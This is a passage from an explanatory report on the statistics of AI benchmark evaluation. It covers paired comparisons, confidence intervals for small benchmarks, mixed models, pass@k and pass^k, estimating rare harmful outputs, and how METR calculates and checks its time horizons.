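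A paired comparison uses this. The evaluator calculates the difference in average score on each task, then takes the standard deviation of those differences and divides by $\sqrt{N}$. In the notation used by Miller, the result estimates

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/m + \sigma_B^2/m}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the two models' means of $p(1-p)$, and $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks of the true difference $p_A - p_B$. If the models find the same tasks hard, $\omega^2$ is small. For a claim about benchmark accuracy, the evaluator leaves it out altogether, and estimates the other two terms from repeated runs.

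When Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, the variation between runs was usually larger than $\omega^2$. Repeated runs therefore help more in a paired comparison than for a single score. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the gap between two typical models had to be 11 points to be statistically significant, meaning that equal models would show such a gap less than 5% of the time. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to 2–4.

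Published scores often come from one run per task, with no results for individual tasks. Wang's rule of thumb for comparing two such scores is that the paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. On 500 tasks with scores near 50%, that is 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about 4.4 points between two models could easily be due to chance.

### Detecting a three-point difference

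Suppose a developer hopes that a new version of a model is 3 points better than the old one. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For 80% of measurements to clear that line, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors above it. So 3 points must be at least 2.8 standard errors, and the standard error can be at most 1.07 points. Rearranging the paired formula gives the number of tasks:

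$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/m + \sigma_B^2/m)}{0.03^2}$$

Give both versions the invented agent's figures, so that $\sigma_A^2 = \sigma_B^2 = 0.143$ and each has a $\text{Var}(p)$ of 0.107. Then $\omega^2 = 2 \times 0.107 \times (1 - \rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two versions' success probabilities across tasks. With 500 tasks, the answer depends on what the developer wants to claim:

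| Claim | Runs needed per task, for each version |
|---|---|
| Better on these 500 tasks | 5 |
| Better on tasks like these, $\rho = 0.9$ | 8 |
| Better on tasks like these, $\rho = 0.5$ | No number is enough |

In the last case, the developer would need about 930 tasks even with unlimited runs, or about 1,180 with ten runs of each. Miller got 969 questions from a similar calculation and advised that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

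A high correlation is realistic for two versions of one model. Wang examined two coding models trained from the same starting point. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as variation between runs did. A developer comparing models this similar can mostly rely on extra runs, but someone comparing less similar models may have to find more tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend nine runs to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement, given the typical variation in their data. Their formula has no $\omega^2$, so these numbers only support claims about the same 500 tasks.

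An evaluator who only needs to rank models can save money by dropping tasks that nearly every model passes or fails. Ndzomga kept only tasks with historical pass rates between 30% and 70%, which cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and mostly preserved the rankings. The reduced sets were much less reliable for predicting the scores themselves when the harness changed.

The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of models compared. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and found at least one "significant" difference 19% of the time. The paper also compared six small open models on 1,497 real questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly when tested one by one, but only three did after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% false-alarm rate by the number of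 comparisons. Free software can apply such corrections, including the package that *evalci* (2026) describes.

### Related tasks

The formulas for generalized accuracy assume that tasks are drawn independently. Many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all of them wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about different passages. With groups of $g$ tasks and a correlation of $r$ between results in the same group, the variance of the average is $1 + (g-1)r$ times as large as it would be for independent tasks. When groups differ in size, evaluators can use a clustered standard error, which estimates the extra variance from the results.

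Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic's models. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The variance was about 3.5 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave only as much information as about 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test, clustering tripled the standard error. Accuracy on the benchmark itself needs no such correction, because the passages and questions are both fixed.

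### Small benchmarks

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. With few tasks, this approximation can be very inaccurate. If an agent solves 18 of 20 tasks, the usual interval runs from 77% to 103%. If it solves all 20, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to 100%, even though the agent could still fail other tasks.

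In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known success probabilities and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer tasks it did so even less often. Bootstrap intervals, which evaluators make by repeatedly resampling their results, also failed on small benchmarks.

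Two simple alternatives worked well. The Wilson interval contains every true rate $\theta$ that is compatible with the observed rate $\hat{p}$:

$$|\hat{p} - \theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{N}}$$

The standard error here depends on the candidate rate $\theta$, so it doesn't fall to zero when the agent solves everything. For 18 out of 20, the interval is 70% to 97%, and for 20 out of 20 it is 84% to 100%. The other method is Bayesian. The evaluator first treats all success rates as equally likely. After $s$ passes and $f$ failures, the updated beliefs follow a Beta$(1+s,\,1+f)$ distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

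The main simulations gave the Bayesian method some advantage, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. With other distributions, its intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones. Both alternatives need one independent result per task, so evaluators can't apply them to 200 runs spread over 20 tasks as if these were 200 tasks. In the simulations with groups of related questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable intervals at every size.

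### Mixed models

Everything so far works from averages of the results. To narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy, NIST used generalized linear mixed models, in which evaluators write down an explicit formula for the success probability. A simple version, for model $j$ on question $i$, is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j - b_i$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty. The left side, the log-odds, converts a probability between 0 and 1 into a number with no upper or lower limit. For a model with an ability of 0, difficulties of −2.2, 0 and 2.2 give success probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The analyst estimates a separate ability for each model but treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. Generalized accuracy is then the average of $p$ over that curve of difficulties.

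NIST applied this approach to its 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a reasoning benchmark) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual benchmark). On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that the chemistry questions were especially hard for the models. Such estimates of difficulty can help evaluators find faulty questions.

The analysis also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of one question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with questions about small tables and the other about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy test, the table test had less variation between runs of one question and more variation between questions. An evaluator with money to spare should therefore add questions to the table test before adding runs.

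The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that each question is equally hard for every model, on the log-odds scale, and that a single number describes each model's ability. It also assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve. That last assumption would be doubtful for the coding benchmark on which 83 of 128 tasks failed all eight times. We can't tell a success probability of 1% from one of 0.01% after eight failures, so the assumed curve, rather than the data, would largely determine the difficulty estimates for those tasks.

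Evaluators can check a mixed model by comparing its estimates with plain averages, as NIST did, or by generating artificial results from the fitted model and seeing whether as many tasks always fail as in the real data. They can also compare its standard errors with those from a paired calculation, which is how Mandujano Reyes caught a mistake. The first version of the paper's mixed model included a term for the subject of each question but not for the question itself, and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two AI models, against 1.28 from the paired calculation. Adding the missing term reduced the standard error to 1.30.

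Predicting new results is a stricter test. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) fitted a larger mixed model to nine agent benchmarks, with extra terms that let a task or harness suit some AI models better than others. They estimated that, with only two or three harnesses per benchmark, even unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of AI model rankings by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared the mixed model's ability estimates with results from four benchmarks they had left out. The average agreement was 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.46 for simple average scores. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 AI models.

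## Scoring several attempts and estimating rare successes

The scores so far describe a single attempt, but many users of a model get more than one. An attacker can try again after a failure, and a company may need the same job to work every morning. Two other measures cover these cases. If a benchmark has $N$ tasks with success probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, and runs are independent, they are

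$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^{\,k}$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs on a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass^k is the chance that all $k$ runs succeed, also averaged over tasks. When $k$ is 1, both equal benchmark accuracy, which many papers therefore call pass@1.

The earlier agent, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on easy, medium and hard tasks, has a pass@1 of 50%. With five attempts, its chance of solving a task at least once is almost 100% for an easy task, 97% for a medium one and 41% for a hard one, so pass@5 is about 79%. Its chance of succeeding on all five attempts is 59% for an easy task, 3% for a medium one and almost zero for a hard one, so pass^5 is about 21%.

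Putting the average of 50% straight into the formulas would give 97% and 3% instead. This assumes that the agent has a 50% chance per attempt on every task, but extra attempts add little on easy tasks and are often not enough on hard ones. If the agent attempts five different tasks, drawn at random, once each, it does have a 97% chance of solving at least one and a 3% chance of solving them all.

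### Estimating both measures from runs

If $c$ of $m$ runs on a task succeeded, the obvious estimate of pass@k for that task is $1-(1-c/m)^k$, but it is too low on average. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 50% of the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and we estimate pass@2 from two runs. A quarter of the time both runs fail and the formula gives 0%. Half the time one run succeeds and it gives 75%, and a quarter of the time both succeed and it gives 100%. The average is 62.5%. The formula's curve flattens as the success rate rises, so overestimating the rate raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The corresponding estimate of pass^k, $(c/m)^k$, is too high on average for a similar reason. In this example it averages 37.5%, while the true value is 25%.

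An unbiased method considers every way of choosing $k$ of the $m$ runs, and counts the fraction of choices with at least one success, or with nothing but successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ things from $a$, which is zero if $b$ is larger than $a$. With 3 successes in 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 21 of them include none of the successes. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 231/252, or 92%, whereas the obvious formula gives 83%. The evaluator then averages these estimates over tasks. The method needs at least $k$ runs of each task, but more are worthwhile because with exactly $k$ runs, the estimate for each task is always 0 or 1.

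Bjarnason and colleagues applied these formulas to their ten runs per task on SWE-bench Verified:

| System | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

If all 500 tasks had been equally hard for DeepSWE-preview, its pass@5 would have been 88%. Across the twelve configurations, the largest gain from five attempts was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym, which rose from about 35% to 60%. That was still below the 64% the same model reached in a single attempt in nano-agent.

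### Choosing between attempts

The right measure depends on whether people can retry, and whether they can recognise a success. Someone breaking into a server can usually do both, so pass@k is the relevant measure, with $k$ set by the attacker's resources. An airline whose agent repeatedly handles the same kind of refund request needs every run to work, which pass^k measures. A user who can't tell a good answer from a bad one gains nothing by generating five and picking one at random, because the chance of getting a good one is still pass@1.

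Generating $n$ answers and keeping one is called best-of-n. If a checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, best-of-n succeeds whenever at least one answer is correct, so its success rate is pass@n. Software that verifies formal mathematical proofs is close to such a checker. Without a checker, evaluators often use majority voting, which keeps the most frequent answer. If a model gets a question right in 10% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in most of the others, voting over 100 answers will almost always fail, although pass@100 is nearly 100%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found many problems that the model solved only rarely.

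Many real checkers are imperfect, such as programmers' tests that miss faults in their code. Suppose the agent in the running example stops at the first solution its checker accepts, and the checker accepts all correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. With one attempt per task, the agent delivers a correct solution on 50% of tasks and a wrong one on 5%. With up to five attempts, these figures rise to 74% and 14%. Most of the later attempts go to hard tasks, where nearly half of the accepted solutions are wrong.

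Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong solution does. If it does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, this agent's harm and good balance out with one attempt, but five attempts do serious net harm. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined the same trade-off for coding models of the time. At this ten-to-one ratio, the best number of attempts was zero for almost all of them, and it was still low when wrong solutions were less harmful.

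### Measuring consistency

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictable they are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with a quantity called outcome consistency:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2\hat{p}_i - 1)^2$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the observed success rate on task $i$. A task that the agent always solves or always fails counts as 1, and a task that it solves half the time counts as 0. With enough runs to know the success probabilities, three agents with an accuracy of 50% would get these results:

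| Agent | pass@5 | pass^5 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on easy, medium and hard tasks | 79% | 21% | 0.43 |
| 0.5 on every task | 97% | 3% | 0 |
| Always solves half the tasks, never the others | 50% | 50% | 1 |

A company could use the third agent safely once it knew which tasks to leave to its staff, but this wouldn't work with the second agent, which fails on different tasks each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to recommend repeated runs for this reason.

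The formula for $C$ has the same weakness as the obvious estimate of pass^k. With only five runs per task, the second agent would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because it would pass some tasks four or five times by luck.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark was GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. The other was τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. They also measured whether agents coped with reworded instructions and faulty tools, and whether an agent's stated confidence matched its results.

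Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while the combined reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained modest even for the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to approach a task. The formula may also be partly responsible, since it gives a high score to a weak model that fails nearly everything. The researchers used one harness per benchmark, and 26 tasks are too few for fine comparisons.

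How consistent an agent needs to be depends on who checks its work. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can benefit from an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks. The same agent could be unacceptable if it issued refunds that nobody reviewed.

### When no run succeeds

In tests of dangerous abilities, the observed success rate is often zero. This doesn't mean that the success probability is zero. If it were 26%, ten runs would all fail about 5% of the time, so ten failures in ten runs are compatible with any probability up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With $n$ failures in $n$ runs, the upper limit is

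$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is good once $n$ is above about 30. A hundred attempts that all fail give an upper limit of 3% on the success probability, and ruling out a probability of 1% takes 299 failures in a row.

Such a limit offers little reassurance if the attacker can make as many attempts as the tester did. A hundred failures can't rule out a 3% chance of success per attempt, and at that rate another hundred independent attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. Even at 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%.

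Combining tasks gives a tighter limit, but only on their average success probability. Ten failures on each of 50 tasks limit that average to 0.6%. One of the tasks could still have a success probability of 26% if the other 49 were impossible.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a single attempt can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once at temperature 0, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times at temperature 1. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

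Another model graded the answers, and at this scale even a very low error rate can distort the results. If the grader wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of the requests that drew only harmless answers would appear to have produced a harmful one. The result for Olmo suggests that the grader's error rate was lower than that on Olmo's answers, but testers should read the flagged answers before counting them as real successes.

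### When attempts are not independent

The figure of 63% assumes that each attempt has the same 1% chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure, or an agent that reads its own error messages before trying again, can do better. An attacker whose first failure alerts the defenders will do worse. Attempts can also share a cause of failure. If a missing file makes a task impossible on the test computer, a hundred runs on that computer provide no more information than one run.

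The 1% must also be the success probability on the particular task, rather than an average across tasks. If an agent always solves one particular task out of a hundred and can never solve the other 99, its average success probability is 1%, and it will still have solved only 1% of the tasks after a hundred attempts at each.

Long tasks raise a similar problem, because many steps have to go right in one run. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks that used business software for jobs such as accounting and customer records. Each task had several checkpoints. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 44% of the available checkpoint credit but completed only 3.8% of the tasks. If a task has 12 checkpoints and an agent has an independent 95% chance of passing each one, it will complete the task only 54% of the time.

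Multiplying average checkpoint pass rates can greatly underestimate how often an agent completes a whole task, because some tasks are easier than others and checkpoints within a task tend to pass or fail together. With a 44% chance at each of 12 independent checkpoints, an agent would complete about one task in 19,000, but Opus 4.7 completed about one in 26. In one accounting task, an agent created a customer record under a person's name instead of the company's, and four later checks failed as a result.

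### Milestones and expert help

At a success probability of one in 1,000, testers need about 1,000 runs to see a single success. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two cheaper methods. The milestone method splits a task into $n$ stages and multiplies the chances of completing each stage once the agent has completed the one before:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(M_1)\times P(M_2 \mid M_1)\times\cdots\times P(M_n \mid M_{n-1})$$

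To measure a later stage, testers start the agent from a point where the earlier work is already done, taken from either a human solution or an agent's successful run. If a task has three stages and the agent has a 10% chance of completing each, 100 runs per stage should give about ten successes at each one. Multiplying the three success rates gives an estimate of about one in 1,000 for the whole task. Running the whole task 300 times instead would probably produce no successes.

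In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ten tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, comparing its estimates with the results of 100 complete runs per task. When a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in order, the observed success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval on one task. When only the final answer counted, as it usually does in practice, the observed rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

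The milestone estimate misses successes that take another route. If an agent completes a task through the listed milestones 1% of the time and by a shortcut 3% of the time, its success probability is 4%, but the milestone estimate is about 1%. The tasks in the experiment were chosen to have a natural order, so the error could be larger for work such as debugging, where people can tackle the parts in many orders. Starting each stage from a tidy human solution could instead make the estimate too high, if the agent's own earlier work would have left it in a worse position.

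In the second method, expert best-of-N, an expert guides the agent. At each step the model generates $N$ possible actions, and the testers rank them by the probability the model assigned to each. The expert picks the first one that seems likely to help. If it is number $i$ on the list, the testers multiply the estimated success probability by $1/(i(i+1))$. An agent that needs more help therefore gets a lower estimate.

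This penalty is too harsh. Each step halves the estimate even if the expert accepts the first action every time, so a ten-step task gets at most $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1%, including when the agent would almost always have completed it alone. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, the estimates were consistently too low and had little relation to the true success rates. A safety institute that relied on either method could greatly underestimate how often a model would succeed at a dangerous task.

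### Estimating rare outputs with an altered model

Expert best-of-N is a flawed version of importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. In importance sampling, the tester draws outputs from an altered process that produces the rare event more often, then weights each success to correct for the alteration. A successful output $x$ counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a success, where $p(x)$ is its probability under the original model and $q(x)$ is its probability under the altered process.

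For example, suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000 under the original model and one in 10 under the altered one. In 500 samples from the altered model, it will appear about 50 times. Each appearance counts as 0.001, and $50 \times 0.001 / 500$ gives the correct one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues built their altered models by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal signals, which made harmful answers more likely. To stay close to the original model, they could also blend the two models' probabilities or switch back to the original partway through an answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. They found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate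 estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

The technique requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. The tests also used single answers from small models. In an agent's run of many thousands of tokens, the ratios $p(x)/q(x)$ can vary so much that a few runs dominate the estimate.

### Extrapolating to more attempts

Testers can also use a modest number of runs to predict pass@k for a much larger $k$. What matters most is how many tasks have a very low success probability, because these are the ones that extra attempts might still solve. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that success probabilities across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They find the curve $f(p)$ that best explains the observed passes and failures, and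 then calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp$$

If all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common, this comes to $k/(k+1)$, which is 83% for five attempts and 99% for 100. The method also assigns each new run to the task with the fewest successes so far, because further runs of an easy task add little information.

A test of the new method used existing sets of 10,000 attempts per problem, covering programming, mathematics and harmful requests. An older method, which fits a straight line on logarithmic axes, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Another method consistently underestimated success rates at large $k$. The new method was the most accurate overall for predictions of up to 1,000 attempts.

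The predictions still depend on the assumed curve. A beta distribution assumes the agent has some chance of solving every task, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as $k$ grows, even if some tasks are impossible for the agent. The data couldn't be used to test probabilities below about one in 10,000. Kazdan and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent, which excludes agents and attackers that learn from their failures.

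A developer may be more worried about millions of different prompts than about repeated attempts with the same one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability of a harmful output for each prompt in a small sample, then extrapolated from the ten highest. If $q_n$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, their method assumes that for large $n$

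$$-\log(-\log q_n) \approx a + b\log n$$

The evaluator fits $a$ and $b$ to those ten prompts and extends the line to larger $n$. In tests with requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, that share fell to 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low.

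Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which Jones and colleagues could calculate without sampling. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. All the tests drew the small and large sets of prompts from the same source, and none examined what happens when attackers change their prompts in response to the model.

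## Turning task results into one scale: time horizons and capability indices

Comparing 60% on one benchmark with 60% on another requires knowing how hard the tasks are. Once models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, its scores also no longer show which models are better. Two research organisations publish scales that should stay useful for longer. METR, a non-profit, expresses a model's ability in human working time. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into an index.

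### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR estimates that the model succeeds half the time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The method plots success against a measurable demand of the task, as Voudouris and colleagues recommend, but it uses only one demand, the time the task takes a person.

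Version 1.1 of the task suite, which METR used in the first half of 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours. Training a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, takes a person about 45 minutes, according to the news site The Decoder. Training an image model to resist deliberate attempts to fool it takes about four hours.

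METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, so 1 hour and 4 hours average to 2 hours. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study of METR's data. METR then runs each model on each task, typically eight times, with limits on time and tokens, and scores each run as pass or fail.

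The next step is to fit a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time $t$, METR assumes that the model's success probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

This is a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from 100% towards 0% as the logarithm of $t$ grows. The parameter $h$ sets where it crosses 50%, and $\beta$ sets how steeply it falls. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

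$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta} \qquad\qquad t_{50\%} = h \qquad\qquad t_{80\%} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose $h$ is 12 hours and $\beta$ is 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon is then $12 \times 0.25^{1/0.6} = 1.19$ hours, or about 71 minutes. The same curve predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks. If $\beta$ were 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours. For recent models, the 80% horizon is roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

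To find $h$ and $\beta$, METR looks for the values that maximise

$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,\big[\,S\log p + (1-S)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $S$ is the observed success rate on a task and $w$ is the task's weight. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, with up to 20 in each, and $w$ is one divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

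METR calculates its margin of error with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the time horizons form the interval. Because the tasks vary between draws, the interval applies to performance on similar tasks, not just the 228 in the suite. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or the assumed shape of the curve.

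### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's long tasks are single pieces of work, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row wouldn't demonstrate a 1,000-hour horizon, because a thousand people could share that work.

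A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks can consistently solve some of them and consistently fail others. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of model–task pairs, every run had the same result, whereas a logistic curve with independent runs predicts about 60%. Someone who relies on a model with a two-hour horizon therefore needs to know which two-hour tasks it can do.

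METR compares agents with skilled people who have about five years of relevant experience on average but have never seen the project, so a task that takes them two hours might take a regular member of the team much less time. METR expects time horizons to differ greatly between fields. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

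### New tasks, new trend

The original paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53 to make version 1.1. The brackets in this table give 95% intervals.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
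| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |

METR changed its testing software at the same time, but attributes most of the differences to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, so progress looks faster. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different population, which means that the quantity being estimated changed as well as the estimate. The lengths assigned to the long tasks are also poorly supported, because METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31.

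### METR's check of its own assumptions

In March 2026 METR published an analysis of how much the horizons depend on its statistical choices. It had just corrected a mistake in its fitting software, which until 3 March also subtracted a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$. Statisticians often use such penalties (regularization) to avoid extreme parameters, but this one made every curve a little too shallow. The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

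A shallow curve gives a strong model a longer 50% horizon because the predicted success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks. A curve through that point reaches 50% at about 9 hours if $\beta$ is 1, and at about 16 hours if $\beta$ is 0.6.

Failures on easy tasks also make the fitted curve shallower. A steep curve might predict 99.9% success on one-minute tasks, so even a few failures there count heavily against it. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that every run on a task shorter than 15 minutes was a success. Although this improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled.

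METR then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the results, including simple rolling averages and curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. For Opus 4.6, the longest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the shortest, and the 80% horizons differed by a factor of two. A logistic curve with the same $\beta$ for every model best predicted results on task families that METR had left out of the fit.

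About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks among the 228 in the full set. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is just good at this kind of task.

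The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. Some tasks therefore look long only because METR overestimated them, and a model that solves one gets credit for a longer task than it did. To estimate the effect, METR multiplied the human times by extra random errors of increasing size, refitted the curves, and extrapolated the trend in the horizons back to zero error. This method is very uncertain, since adding about as much error as the data already contain increased Opus 4.6's horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

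| Opus 4.6, logistic curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 12 h | about 70 min |
| Every run on tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h | over 2 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Corrected for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 76 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min | 61 min |

METR notes that the estimates from these alternatives mostly fall within the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. But nearly all the alternatives shorten the 50% horizon, so the headline figure for the strongest models METR had tested by then is more likely to be too long than too short.

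### When models reach the end of the tasks

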